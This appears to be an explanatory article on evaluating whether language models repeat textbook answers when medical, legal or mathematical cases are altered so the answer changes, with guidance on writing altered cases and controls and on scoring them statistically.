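# How language models fall back on textbook answers when professional questions are altered

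## What a textbook case is and how one changed fact defeats it

Leading large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now pass licensing exams in law and medicine, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Exam questions mostly describe standard situations, but real cases often differ from them in one important respect. A patient may have every sign of a common illness and one finding that rules it out, or a contract may fit the usual rule except for a single clause. To see how models handle such cases, researchers ask a standard question, then change one fact so that the standard answer becomes wrong and ask again. Models sometimes give the standard answer anyway. Papers on the subject call this memorisation, recitation or the Einstellung effect (a term from the psychology of problem solving),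 but these terms are not always used in the same way.

### What a model learns from its training text

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word that could come next. During training, an algorithm compares the model's predictions with the words that actually follow in an enormous body of text, and adjusts the weights to make its predictions slightly better. Nobody writes in rules of pharmacology or contract law. The weights come to reflect which words, facts and conclusions tend to go together. Some of these regularities are shallow and some amount to usable knowledge, and a correct answer alone does not show which kind produced it.

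A reasoning model has had further training to write out intermediate steps before its final answer, which has brought particular gains in mathematics, coding and science. The model predicts its answer from text that includes these steps, so an awkward fact is more likely to influence the answer if the model has written it down. The fact may still have no effect, because the model can also use the steps to argue for the answer it was already likely to give.

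Professional teaching material is unusually repetitive because teachers illustrate a rule with a situation in which it applies cleanly, and they pick the same situations as each other. Medical students learn the typical picture of each common disease so well that they can later recognise it almost on sight, which UCSF's *The Role of Clinical Reasoning in Diagnostic Excellence* calls a "doorway diagnosis". Law students learn that common-law courts do not enforce the promise of a gift, because the other side gave nothing in return. Finance students price a plain bond by discounting its fixed payments. Textbooks, question banks and revision sites then rework these cases repeatedly.

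Much of this material ends up online. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that the questions in MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exams that includes professional law and medicine, are widely available on the web. The paper warns that this does not prove a model has memorised them, and it tests for memorisation by rewording the questions. If accuracy falls when only the wording changes, the model was relying partly on familiar wording. Changing a fact is a different test, because the wording stays nearly the same but the right answer changes.

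A textbook case is a standard teaching case with a well-known answer. An altered case is a textbook case edited so that the well-known answer is no longer right, and the decisive change is the edited fact that overturns the answer. If the promisor makes the gift promise by deed, English courts will enforce it. If the issuer of the bond may repay it early, the plain calculation gives too high a price, because the issuer will repay when that suits the issuer and not the holder. Many edits are not decisive. In *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) put the same medical question to a model 15 times and shifted the patient's age by up to ten days between runs, because such a shift makes no clinical difference.

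A remembered answer is an answer to the altered case that fits the textbook case instead. The term means only that the model's answer matches the textbook one, and doesn't imply that the model stored it. A model can give a remembered answer to a question it has never seen, because seeing thousands of similar questions with the same answer is enough.

### A cue, a default and a blocker

*Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026) clearly explains how a decisive change works. It uses mARC, a set of 100 multiple-choice medical questions on which the best reasoning models of 2025 scored about as well as five physicians. The following example from the paper concerns a patient who takes anticoagulants, drugs that slow blood clotting, and whose alertness has dropped.

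1. The cue, C, is that the patient takes anticoagulants. Reduced alertness, S, goes with it, but many conditions cause that.
2. Clinicians hold a default rule, written C ⇒def H: in an anticoagulated patient, suspect H, a bleed in the brain. A default rule holds in ordinary cases and allows exceptions. On C and S alone, a CT scan of the head is the obvious next step.
3. The same vignette contains a blocker, B: the patient has anencephaly, here meaning that the brain is entirely absent.
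4. Background medical knowledge, K, includes two rules without exceptions. A brain bleed requires a brain, and anencephaly entails that there is none.
5. From K and B together it follows that H is false, or in symbols K ∪ {B} ⊢ ¬H. The patient cannot have a brain bleed.
6. The symptom S still has no explanation, so the right answer is to obtain more clinical information. Ordering the CT scan is the trap, the unrevised default.

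The blocker leaves the cue in place, since the patient still takes anticoagulants and those drugs still make bleeding more likely. But the drugs no longer justify inferring a brain bleed, because a rule without exceptions excludes it, however strong the suspicion. A reader who checks only for the familiar features will therefore notice nothing wrong.

Most altered cases are less absolute than the missing brain. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs of cases for *MedEinst* by replacing the findings that distinguish one disease from a close competitor, so that the evidence points to the competitor. The old diagnosis is then less well supported than the new one, but still possible. Cue, default and blocker still describe these cases, but somebody has to judge whether the new finding is decisive, which isn't necessary when the brain is missing.

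In the full question, Kim and colleagues describe a lethargic 40-year-old with an invented condition, "Nobrain syndrome", who has no brain or brainstem, is on life support, and takes aspirin and warfarin (an anticoagulant). His EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, does not show the normal rhythm. The options are a CT scan for bleeding, an MRI scan for stroke, a repeat EEG, additional history, and plasma with vitamin K to reverse the warfarin. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, chose the plasma and vitamin K, with the explanation that lethargy and an abnormal EEG suggested a possible bleed inside the skull.

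GPT-4o reached the default conclusion, a suspected brain bleed, but went straight to treating it instead of picking the CT scan, the option that Shidara and colleagues mark as the trap. A scorer who counts only CT scans would record this as an ordinary mistake, while one who reads the explanation would see that the model had fallen back on the default conclusion. Anyone who tests for this error therefore has to decide in advance whether the remembered answer is a conclusion or an action.

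It is also odd to call a person without a brain "lethargic". Kim and colleagues concede, in the journal version of November 2025, that such cases are unlikely to occur in practice, and say they aim to find ways in which models fail. The absurdity helps to show the structure, because no physician will dispute the blocker, but such cases are a poor guide to how often the error would occur on a ward.

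Both papers suggest that a model would follow the cue because training on next-word prediction favours familiar completions over rare ones. This explanation is plausible, but a wrong answer to one such question cannot confirm it.

### Three terms from psychology and medicine

*The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, defines the Einstellung effect as the first idea that comes to mind in a familiar situation blocking other options. A psychologist first demonstrated the effect experimentally in 1942. The Betsy Lehman Center's *Cognitive Errors Taxonomy* (2023) defines anchoring as fixing on a particular symptom or piece of information early on and then failing to adjust. Premature closure is accepting a diagnosis before checking it against the remaining evidence.

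Clinicians do not clearly separate anchoring from premature closure. UCSF's table of biases lists them in a single row, and Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, regard premature closure as a consequence of the confidence that a misleading early finding creates, not as a bias. Anchoring, premature closure and the Einstellung effect all describe mental processes, whereas a remembered answer is an output that several processes could produce. Physicians reviewed Kim and colleagues' questions and found them reasonable, which supports the medical content. But Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally validated that the questions measure the Einstellung effect, and Shidara and colleagues still listed that work as pending in January 2026.

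### What has to be shown before the error can be claimed

Chen and colleagues give a definition that does not depend on anyone's theory of the process. Let x^c be the control case, the unaltered member of a pair, and y the right diagnosis for it. Let x^t be the altered case, whose right diagnosis is something else. A model f shows the effect if and only if

f(x^c) = y and f(x^t) = y.

In words, the model solves the original case, fails the altered one, and does so by repeating the original answer, y. Two equations cover all three conditions because y is wrong for the altered case, so a model that repeats it fails.

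Each condition is needed. A model that cannot solve the original has no correct answer to fall back on. A model that solves the original but gives some third diagnosis for the altered case has made a different mistake, perhaps because the new facts confused it. Repeating the original answer suggests that the model is relying on the textbook case, and researchers also count such repeated answers outside the professions. *LastingBench* (2025) reworded general-knowledge questions so that they contradicted the originals, and Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, still gave the original answer to 40% of the contradictory questions from one widely used set.

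By this standard, GPT-4o's answer about the missing brain is only suggestive, because the mARC questions have no unaltered versions to compare them with. A researcher could quickly write one by deleting the syndrome but keeping the warfarin, the aspirin and the lethargy, then see what the model orders.

Even on a complete pair, a model can meet the definition by luck. Chen and colleagues chose cases in which the two competing diagnoses started out almost equally probable, so a model that picked between them at random would give the original diagnosis to both members of a pair a quarter of the time, without favoring the textbook answer. One pair is therefore weak evidence, and the pattern has to recur over many pairs and repeated runs more often than guessing would produce it.

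It is hard to rule out that the model doesn't know the rule. Success on the control case shows that it can recognise the original disease, but not that it knows the competing disease or knows that the changed finding separates the two. A model that lacked this knowledge could still satisfy both equations. Experiments on people rule out difficulty as the explanation by giving the altered problem alone to a control group, who solve it. The equivalent test for a language model is to ask for the rule directly, without a vignette. Kim and colleagues instead kept only questions that at least two of three physicians thought reasonable for a new medical graduate, which makes ignorance less likely but does not test the model for it. Ignorance and reliance on the textbook answer may also be hard to separate in principle, since Al Essa and colleagues argue that physicians fall for misleading findings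 largely when they don't know what distinguishes look-alike diseases.

Misreading is another rival explanation. In more than 35% of the errors that Chen and colleagues examined in GPT-5, the model ignored the decisive symptom. They class this as a form of the Einstellung effect, but it could be plain inattention. To find out, one can check whether the model also ignores facts of the same kind when no familiar answer competes with them. A model may also read the changed question correctly, take the change for a typo, and silently answer the question it assumes was intended. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), which tested 23 models on subtly modified school-level problems, raises this possibility.

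A model that accepts a false statement in the question makes nearly the opposite error from one that gives a remembered textbook answer and ignores a stated fact, but the same reply can contain both errors. Another mARC question describes a four-year-old who was born without a left arm, lost the right arm below the elbow a month ago, and arrives with broken legs after a car accident. An experienced nurse has measured a dangerously low blood pressure on the right arm. The correct choice is to start intravenous fluids, but OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, chose to repeat the measurement with a cuff on the forehead.

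Rechecking a doubtful reading is a standard reflex, and Kim and colleagues see that reflex in o1's answer. But o1 wrote that the child had no limb suitable for a cuff, although an amputation below the elbow leaves the upper arm, where a cuff normally goes. Its answer also relied on the wrong option's false premise that a forehead cuff exists. Kim and colleagues found the same false premise in the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and identified it as the source of that model's error. The o1 answer is therefore consistent with a reflex, a misreading, a gap in knowledge and a false premise. To tell these apart, a tester would need to ask the same question about a child with two healthy arms, and ask separately whether blood pressure can be measured on the forehead.

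## How to alter a textbook case so that its answer changes

Most of these rival explanations are easier to rule out while writing a test than while reading the answers to it. The tester chooses a textbook case that the model solves, writes down the fact that determines its answer, makes one edit that changes this fact, has experts confirm the new answer, and checks the edited text for oddities. The tester may well have to revise the edit after the experts review it, as in the example below.

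### A case of appendicitis, edited twice

A 22-year-old man has pain that began around his navel and has since moved to the lower right side of his abdomen. He feels sick, has a mild fever, and flinches when a doctor presses on the sore spot. The textbook answer is appendicitis. A tester should give the model the case repeatedly and keep it only if the model gives that answer nearly every time, so that chance has little effect on the result.

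The answer to a case may depend on a fact that the text doesn't state. A textbook appendicitis case, for example, mentions the man's pain and fever but not that he has an appendix, because every reader assumes it. It helps to write the assumption out ("the patient has an appendix that can become inflamed"), because the edit has to make that sentence false.

The obvious edit is to add "He had his appendix out eight years ago" and change nothing else. If the tester also changed the man's age or removed the fever, nobody could tell which change the model had noticed or missed.

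A surgeon reviewing the edited case would object that an appendectomy can leave a stump of the appendix, which can become inflamed and cause the same symptoms. Gupta (2026), in *Stump Appendicitis*, a review of published cases, puts the historical estimate at about 1 in 50,000 and notes that doctors often diagnose the condition late because they think the earlier operation rules it out. Dikicier, Altintoprak and colleagues (2018), in *Stump appendicitis*, found five cases among 3,130 appendectomies at one centre. These occurred between 4 and 11 years after the first operation, so the eight-year gap in the edited case fits the condition rather well.

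The objection still stands even though an inflamed stump is rare, because both figures describe appendectomies in general. The tester needs to know how common an inflamed stump is among people who come back with exactly these symptoms. If a model still answers "appendicitis", a scorer cannot tell whether it is repeating the textbook answer or referring to the stump.

The edit therefore has to be stronger. One option is to add that the surgeon left a very short stump. *Point-of-care ultrasound diagnosis of stump appendicitis in the emergency department* cites a 60-year review in which no reported case had a stump shorter than half a centimetre. But case reports often leave out the stump's length, as Gupta points out, so this is weak evidence that short stumps are safe. A clean CT scan would help more, but it would add a test result that the original case lacks.

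The best solution is to change the operation in the patient's history. For severe cases, Gupta lists operations that remove the caecum, the part of the bowel the appendix grows from. Without a caecum, there is no appendix stump. The edit becomes "After a car accident eight years ago, surgeons removed the right half of his colon, including the caecum and the whole appendix." This blocker has no exceptions, like the missing brain in the mARC question, but a physician could plausibly meet this patient.

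The edit rules out appendicitis but doesn't yet give the case a new answer. Gupta's list of conditions that resemble appendicitis includes inflammation at the end of the small bowel, a stone in the ureter, a hernia, and Meckel's diverticulitis, which is inflammation of a pouch in the small bowel that some people have from birth. An open question would therefore have several defensible answers, so the tester can offer four options instead: appendicitis, Meckel's diverticulitis, an inflamed gallbladder, and diverticulitis of the left colon. Appendicitis is the best answer to the original case because it is much more common than Meckel's diverticulitis. After the edit, only Meckel's diverticulitis still fits pain on the lower right. Several surgeons should answer the edited case without seeing the intended answer, and if they disagree, the tester should rewrite or drop it.

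The last check is for artefacts, meaning contradictions or unintended clues that the edit has introduced. If the original says that the man's abdomen has no scars, that detail now contradicts his history. The edit gives a car accident as the reason for the operation because bowel cancer or Crohn's disease would suggest new causes for the pain. Chen and colleagues had physicians check a sample of their MedEinst pairs for such artefacts and for unnecessarily large edits.

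The phrase "including the caecum and the whole appendix" makes the case easier, because the model doesn't need to know what the operation removes. A wrong answer then more clearly shows that the model neglected a stated fact rather than lacked knowledge. A tester who leaves the phrase out should also ask the model, without any vignette, whether someone can get appendicitis after losing the right half of the colon.

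### What each kind of edit tests

A blocker is only one way to change the answer. The table lists five kinds of edit, what each one tests, and where it tends to go wrong.

| Edit | Example | What it tests | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a finding | Swap the typical findings of one disease for those of a look-alike | Whether the model weighs the evidence that separates two close answers | Both answers stay possible, so experts have to judge |
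| Add a blocker | The missing caecum | Whether one fact can override a strong cue | Exceptions to the blocker, such as the stump |
| Remove a needed premise | Delete the date from a question about a time limit | Whether the model notices the gap and asks | The model may fill the gap with a sensible assumption |
| Move a value past a threshold | Change the age of a contract claim from five years to seven | Whether the model applies the limit that holds in this case | The model may not know the limit |
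| Replace the correct option | Keep the vignette and put "none of the above" in place of the right answer | Whether the model rejects options that merely look familiar | The facts stay the same, so this is a test of the options and not of an exception |

When an answer depends on a threshold, a tester can alter the case by changing either the value compared with the threshold or the threshold that applies. In English law, a claim on an ordinary contract generally expires after six years, and a claim on a deed after twelve. One edit changes the date so that the claim is seven years old and has expired. Another keeps the seven years but makes the contract a deed, so the claim is still in time. Some of Kim and colleagues' medical questions use the second kind of change. They put a laboratory value near a familiar cut-off and then describe a patient to whom that cut-off does not apply, so the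 right decision is often to withhold treatment.

When a premise is removed from a case, the answer format has to let the model say that something is missing. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a mathematics benchmark in which key data is deleted from some problems. In medicine, 53 of the 100 mARC questions offer the option to seek more clinical data. That option has to be wrong in a fair number of questions, or a model that always chose it would look careful.

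### An edit that should change nothing

A model may fail an altered case simply because the extra sentence confuses it. To check for this, the tester writes a second control with an edit that changes the wording but not the answer. In the appendicitis case, this version could state that surgeons removed the man's left kidney after the accident. That sentence is about as long as the decisive one and also describes major surgery, but the answer is still appendicitis. If the model answers "appendicitis" to the original, the kidney version and the colon version, it has missed the one edit that changes the answer. If it also gets the kidney version wrong, any surgical history may confuse it, and its failure on the colon version is weak evidence that it fell back on the textbook answer.

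*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) calls such checks invariance tests, a term from a 2020 method for testing language software. Models often fail them. The paper cites an experiment on school arithmetic in which adding one clause that only seemed relevant cut accuracy by up to 65%. For *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models* (2025), Cai, Wang and colleagues added irrelevant medical information to exam questions and had clinicians validate the changes.

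That validation matters because a rewording can accidentally change the meaning. According to *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), many meaning-preserving rewordings risk making the question ambiguous, and its own tests use only fixed, mechanical changes to the text. Such changes avoid the ambiguity but don't resemble an added fact. Shifting a patient's age by a few days, as Kim and colleagues did, is also too small a change to match a new sentence. Experts should therefore answer the harmless version too.

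### MATH-Perturb: a simple and a hard version of each problem

The clearest example of two kinds of edit comes from mathematics, where experts rarely dispute the right answer. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a public collection from American high-school competitions, and had 12 doctoral students write two new versions of each. The simple version can be solved by the same method as the original. In the hard version, a small change makes that method fail, so the solver needs a more difficult one. Both versions have new answers, so reciting the old answer is always wrong. An independent annotator checked each answer, and the team rechecked every problem on which o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, disagreed with the students.

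In one original problem, ten people sit around a table and three are picked at random. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and the first and second must be neighbours, as must the second and third. The second presenter therefore has to sit in the middle, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, reduced the new condition to "all three sit together" and answered 1/12.

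Huang and colleagues tested 18 models without tools such as a code interpreter. These are the scores of six of them, in percent:

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

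The strongest models lost little or nothing on the simple version, so editing alone did little to lower their scores. All six scored 13 to 23 points lower on the hard version than on the simple one. This drop doesn't measure reliance on memory, because the hard version also requires harder mathematics, so even a model that had never seen the originals would do worse on it.

Huang and colleagues therefore looked at problems where a model had solved the original or the simple version but failed the hard one. There were 56 for o1-mini and 115 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After reading 20 errors, they attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods, meaning that the model had assumed the old conditions still held or had used the old technique without checking that it applied. These shares are rough. If the team read 20 errors per model, o1-mini's 40% is eight errors,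 with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 61%.

When a model applies a textbook method to an altered calculation, it seldom repeats the textbook answer. On the hard versions, o1-mini gave the original problem's answer in only 9 of its 60 errors, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 13 of 171, because an old method applied to new numbers usually produces a new wrong number. In diagnosis, however, the old reasoning tends to lead to the old answer. For calculations such as the price of a bond, the tester should therefore work out in advance what the textbook method gives on the altered case, and count that figure as the remembered answer.

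A single run can also be misleading. Huang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the round-table problem 20 times. It answered correctly ten times, and only three of the ten wrong answers came from the mistake described above.

Huang and colleagues also tried showing each model the original problem and its solution first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 58% to 83% on the simple versions but only from 39% to 49% on the hard ones. On the hard versions, o1-mini's score did not change, because it solved 24 problems it had previously failed and failed 24 it had previously solved. Huang and colleagues attribute the new failures to the misleading example. Part of the change is probably variation between runs, since o1-mini solved a different hard problem in only 15 of 20 attempts. Either way, a tester should give the model the original and the altered case in separate conversations.

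These models date from 2024. *RIDE* (2025) tested 23 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5 and Grok 4, on rewritten mathematics problems. Scores fell by 21.7% on average relative to the originals, and generally by less for proprietary models. But *RIDE* aims to make the problems harder, so its figures have the same limitation as those for the hard versions of MATH-Perturb.

### Ignoring a typo and ignoring a changed task

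A model that ignored every edit would look perfectly robust on edits that don't change the answer, but would fail on every edit that does. Scoring only one kind of edit can therefore make such a model look good, or a careful model look bad.

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on edited versions of 50 problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises. They changed each problem in up to ten successive steps. One series of edits deleted words, a second swapped a pivotal word such as "max" for "min", and a third replaced ordinary words with obscure jargon. They ran the 11,853 programs the models wrote against the tests for the original problem, so a program that passed had solved the original task, whatever the edited text asked for.

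About 85% of the programs still passed after the deletions. Ismailov and Asanova report this rate for problems with 90% of the text removed, but if each step deleted a tenth of the remaining words, as their methods section describes, about a third of the text would be left after ten steps. It is also debatable whether passing is good here. Ignoring a few missing words is sensible, but a heavily cut problem no longer defines a task, and a careful programmer would ask what was wanted. The models could not ask, because the prompt required code.

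After the word swaps, 46% of the programs still solved the original problem, so Ismailov and Asanova conclude that only 54% adapted. The true share that adapted could be lower, because a program that fails the old tests may be broken, and the models failed 8% to 15% of the unedited problems. It could also be higher, because correct solutions to some edited problems may still have passed the old tests, as Ismailov and Asanova concede. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the swaps, and the paper describes no human check that each one changed the answer.

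The prompts also kept the original function name, so a request for a minimum could appear beside a function named after a maximum. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced the name with the neutral word "solved", the share of programs that still passed after a swap fell from 46% to 34%. So some answers that looked remembered came from a clue that the edit had left in place, like a missing scar in the appendicitis case.

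The jargon edits show why experts have to confirm the new answer. One problem is to count the segments in a string, where a segment is an unbroken run of non-space characters. The edited versions replaced "characters" with "phonemes" (speech sounds), "morphemes" and similar terms. All six models still split the text at the spaces, which Ismailov and Asanova count as falling back on the known task. But if "non-space phonemes" means anything in a written string, runs of them still end at the spaces, so the old program is arguably still right.

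Reasoning models returned to the original solution four percentage points more often than other models after jargon edits, and the difference after word swaps was not statistically significant. When a reasoning model's explanation changed noticeably, its program still passed the original tests more than half the time. So an explanation that mentions the new fact is poor evidence that the model used it.

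### Why a published test set loses value

An altered case works only while the model has not seen it together with its answer. Once a test is on the web, later models may train on it and learn the altered case as they learned the textbook one. Kim and colleagues posted the mARC questions publicly, so if later models score higher on them, the models may have become more flexible, or they may have seen "Nobrain syndrome" during training.

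MATH-Perturb shows how large this effect can be. Its problems come from both the training set and the test set of MATH. MetaMath-13B, a small mathematics model, solved 32% of the original training problems but only 5% of the original test problems. When the training problems were altered in simple ways that left the method unchanged, it solved 7%. The stronger models show no such gap between training and test problems. For example, o1-mini solved about 94% of the originals from each set.

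Testers can keep their cases private, write new edits for each round, or generate entirely new questions. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa et al., 2026) automates the last approach in a benchmark called MedEvalArena. Six leading models of November 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each wrote difficult board-style medical questions. The same six models judged every question, and a question was kept if at least four judges found it logically valid and at least four rated its medical accuracy 3 or more out of 5. Each model kept writing until it had 50 valid questions, and all six then took the combined 300-question exam.

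The share of questions that survived ranged from 95% for GPT-5.1 to 46% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Prem and colleagues compared the final 300 with more than 206,000 public items and found no copies or near-copies. Their method detects shared wording, so it would miss a familiar case told in new words. The models scored between 85.7% and 91.7% on the exam, too close together for a test of this size to separate them. On a subset of 90 questions, five physicians scored 85.6%. The six models together scored 94.4%, with a question counted as correct if at least three of them got it right, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

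The MedEvalArena questions are new, but they are not altered versions of other cases, and a new question can still have a familiar answer. A score of 90% on them therefore does not show that a model would respond correctly to a change that alters the answer. A tester could, however, generate a new textbook case in this way and then edit it by hand.

Filtering altered cases with model judges would be risky, because a judge that falls back on the textbook answer would presumably mark a sound altered case as having the wrong answer key and reject it. The test would then lose the cases it needs. Prem and colleagues found that four of the six models were more likely to give a question the top mark for accuracy if they had answered it correctly. On the 79 questions to which all six judges gave the top mark, the models averaged 98.3%, against 88.2% on the whole exam, so a stricter filter kept the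 easier questions. Chen and colleagues also filtered their pairs with model judges, and physicians then checked a sample drawn only from the pairs that had passed. Experts should also check some of the rejected cases.

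## How to score paired original and altered cases

Once experts have approved a set of pairs, the tester gives a model both members of each pair in separate conversations and counts the results. Call the number of pairs N and the number of control cases the model solved S. On the altered versions of those S cases, the model gives the right answer K times, the remembered answer T times and some other wrong answer E times, so S = K + T + E. Three scores follow from these counts:

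- control accuracy = S / N
- robust accuracy = K / N
- trap rate = T / S

Chen and colleagues use the same formulas for MedEinst, but call the scores baseline accuracy, robust accuracy and Bias Trap Rate. Only the trap rate is divided by S, because the error counts only when the model has solved the control case.

Other papers use the same ratio under different names. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) calls it the bypass rate and applies it to questions about a document that has been edited so that the correct answer changes. *VisualTrust* (2026) adds misleading on-screen claims to videos and reports a trap-flip rate, the share of previously correct answers that switch to a wrong answer chosen in advance.

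Plain accuracy, the share of all altered cases that the model gets right, is a simpler score, but it mixes several kinds of failure. A model that gets 48 of 100 altered cases right may have repeated the textbook answer in the other 52, or it may know too little medicine to solve either case in most pairs. Plain accuracy also gives credit for some correct answers that mean little. A model that answers "Meckel's diverticulitis" for every pain on the lower right side gets the altered appendicitis case right and the original wrong. Plain accuracy counts this as a success, but robust accuracy does not.

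### Why the model with the lower trap rate can be worse

The following figures are invented. Two models each answer the same 100 pairs.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Control cases solved | 80 | 50 |
| Altered version right | 48 | 30 |
| Remembered answer | 24 | 10 |
| Other error | 8 | 10 |
| Control accuracy | 80% | 50% |
| Robust accuracy | 48% | 30% |
| Trap rate | 30% | 20% |

B has a lower trap rate than A, but it is no better at responding to the decisive change. Both models were right on 60% of the altered cases whose controls they had solved (48 of 80 for A and 30 of 50 for B). Half of B's errors on these cases were remembered answers, compared with three-quarters of A's.

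The trap rate also ignores the 50 control cases that B failed, which are ordinary cases that a user would expect a model to solve. In a clinic where nine cases in ten are textbook cases and one in ten is altered, B would be right on only 53% of cases and A on 77%, even if B solved all 50 altered cases whose controls it failed and A solved none of the 20 whose controls it failed. One could still prefer B if its other errors did far less harm than remembered answers, for instance because a physician notices an odd diagnosis sooner than a familiar wrong one. Showing this would require evidence about harm, which none of these scores provides.

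The two trap rates also describe different cases. A solved 30 more controls than B, and those were probably harder. Suppose A solved all 50 controls that B solved, and gave 8 of its 24 remembered answers on those cases and 16 on the other 30. A's trap rate on the shared cases would be 16%, lower than B's 20%, even though its overall rate is higher. Testers should therefore also compare trap rates on the controls that both models solved. With many models, the shared set may become very small, and a statistical model that estimates how hard each question is may work better. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, describes such models.

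Real results show the same pattern as the invented ones. In MedEinst, the small medical model Lingshu-7B has a lower trap rate than GPT-5 (37% vs. 52%) but also a lower robust accuracy (3% vs. 16%).

### How precise the trap rate is

A's trap rate of 30% rests on 24 remembered answers in 80 solved controls. With other pairs of the same kind, the count would have come out somewhat differently. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the underlying rate. For an observed share p among n cases, its limits are

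(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.30 and n = 80, the interval runs from about 21% to 41%. For B, with 10 remembered answers in 50, it runs from about 11% to 33%. The two ranges overlap so much that the data do not show which model has the lower rate.

The simpler formula that most people learn, p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small shares. For 2 remembered answers in 40, its lower limit is about −2%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval runs from about 1% to 17%. The *Confidence intervals* page of NIST's statistics handbook recommends the Wilson interval partly because its lower limit cannot be negative.

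Because n counts only solved controls, a weak model needs more pairs for the same precision. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between trap rates of 30% and 20%, a tester would need roughly 290 solved controls per model. B solves only half of its controls, so it would need about 580 pairs. Miller (2024) reaches a similar order of magnitude for ordinary accuracy in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, where detecting a three-point difference between two models takes about 970 questions under assumptions he calls reasonable.

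These calculations assume that the pairs are independent, but five edits of one appendicitis case are not, because a model that knows little about the appendix may fail all five. Treating the textbook case, rather than the edit, as the unit when estimating the error corrects for this. On a reading test in which several questions share a passage, Miller found that the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) was three times as large once he accounted for the grouping.

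### Comparing two models with the McNemar test

Models A and B answered the same pairs, so a tester can compare them pair by pair instead of by their totals. The McNemar test does this for success-or-failure results. Here, a model succeeds on a pair when it gets both the control case and the altered case right. Suppose both models succeeded on 24 pairs, only A on 24, only B on 6, and neither on 46.

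The test uses only the 30 pairs on which the models differ. If they were equally good, each of those pairs would be as likely to favour A as B, so the split should be close to 15 and 15. The observed split gives

z = (24 − 6) / √(24 + 6) = 3.3,

and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about once in a thousand tests.

This result depends on how many pairs both models succeeded on, as well as on the totals of 48 and 30. If the models never succeeded on the same pair, the split would be 48 to 30 and z would be 2.0. If A also succeeded wherever B did, the split would be 18 to 0 and z would be 4.2. Checking a comparison therefore requires the result for each pair.

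This formula is less reliable when the models differ on only a few pairs, and the traditional advice in that case is to use an exact version of the test. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five versions across 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and found the exact version far too cautious. A test at the 5% level may raise false alarms up to 5% of the time, but the exact version's rate barely exceeded 3% even with 100 pairs, so it misses real differences.

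"The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data" recommends the mid-p version of the test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. Its false positive rate never went above 5% in the paper's scenarios. In one of the paper's medical examples, the pairs whose two results differed split 16 to 6. The exact version gives p = 0.053 and the mid-p version gives p = 0.035, so only the mid-p result passes the usual 5% threshold. Testers should choose a version before seeing the data.

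For trap rates, the test applies only to pairs whose controls both models solved. In the example with 50 shared controls, A gave 8 remembered answers and B gave 10. If both models gave remembered answers on 5 of the same pairs, A alone did so on 3 pairs and B alone on 5. The mid-p value is 0.51, so there is no evidence of a difference. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends paired comparison to more than two models.

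### Running the same question several times

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, warns that one model's score can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models.

Repeating each question reduces this noise but can't eliminate it. In Miller's worked example, where the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining variance comes from which questions are in the test.

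Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, unless the tester wants to study the model at that setting. Lowering it seems to take less computation, but it can change how often the model is right. In one of his examples, questions the model had answered correctly 60% of the time became right every time, and those it had answered correctly 40% of the time became wrong every time. The answers no longer varied between runs, but the variance between questions tripled.

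Repeated runs also make it harder to define a solved control, since a model may solve the same control in seven runs out of ten. One option is to weight each pair by a, the share of control runs that were right. If b is the share of altered runs that gave the remembered answer, the trap rate is the sum of a × b over all pairs, divided by the sum of a. A pair with a = 0.9 and b = 0.3 adds 0.27 to the numerator and 0.9 to the denominator.

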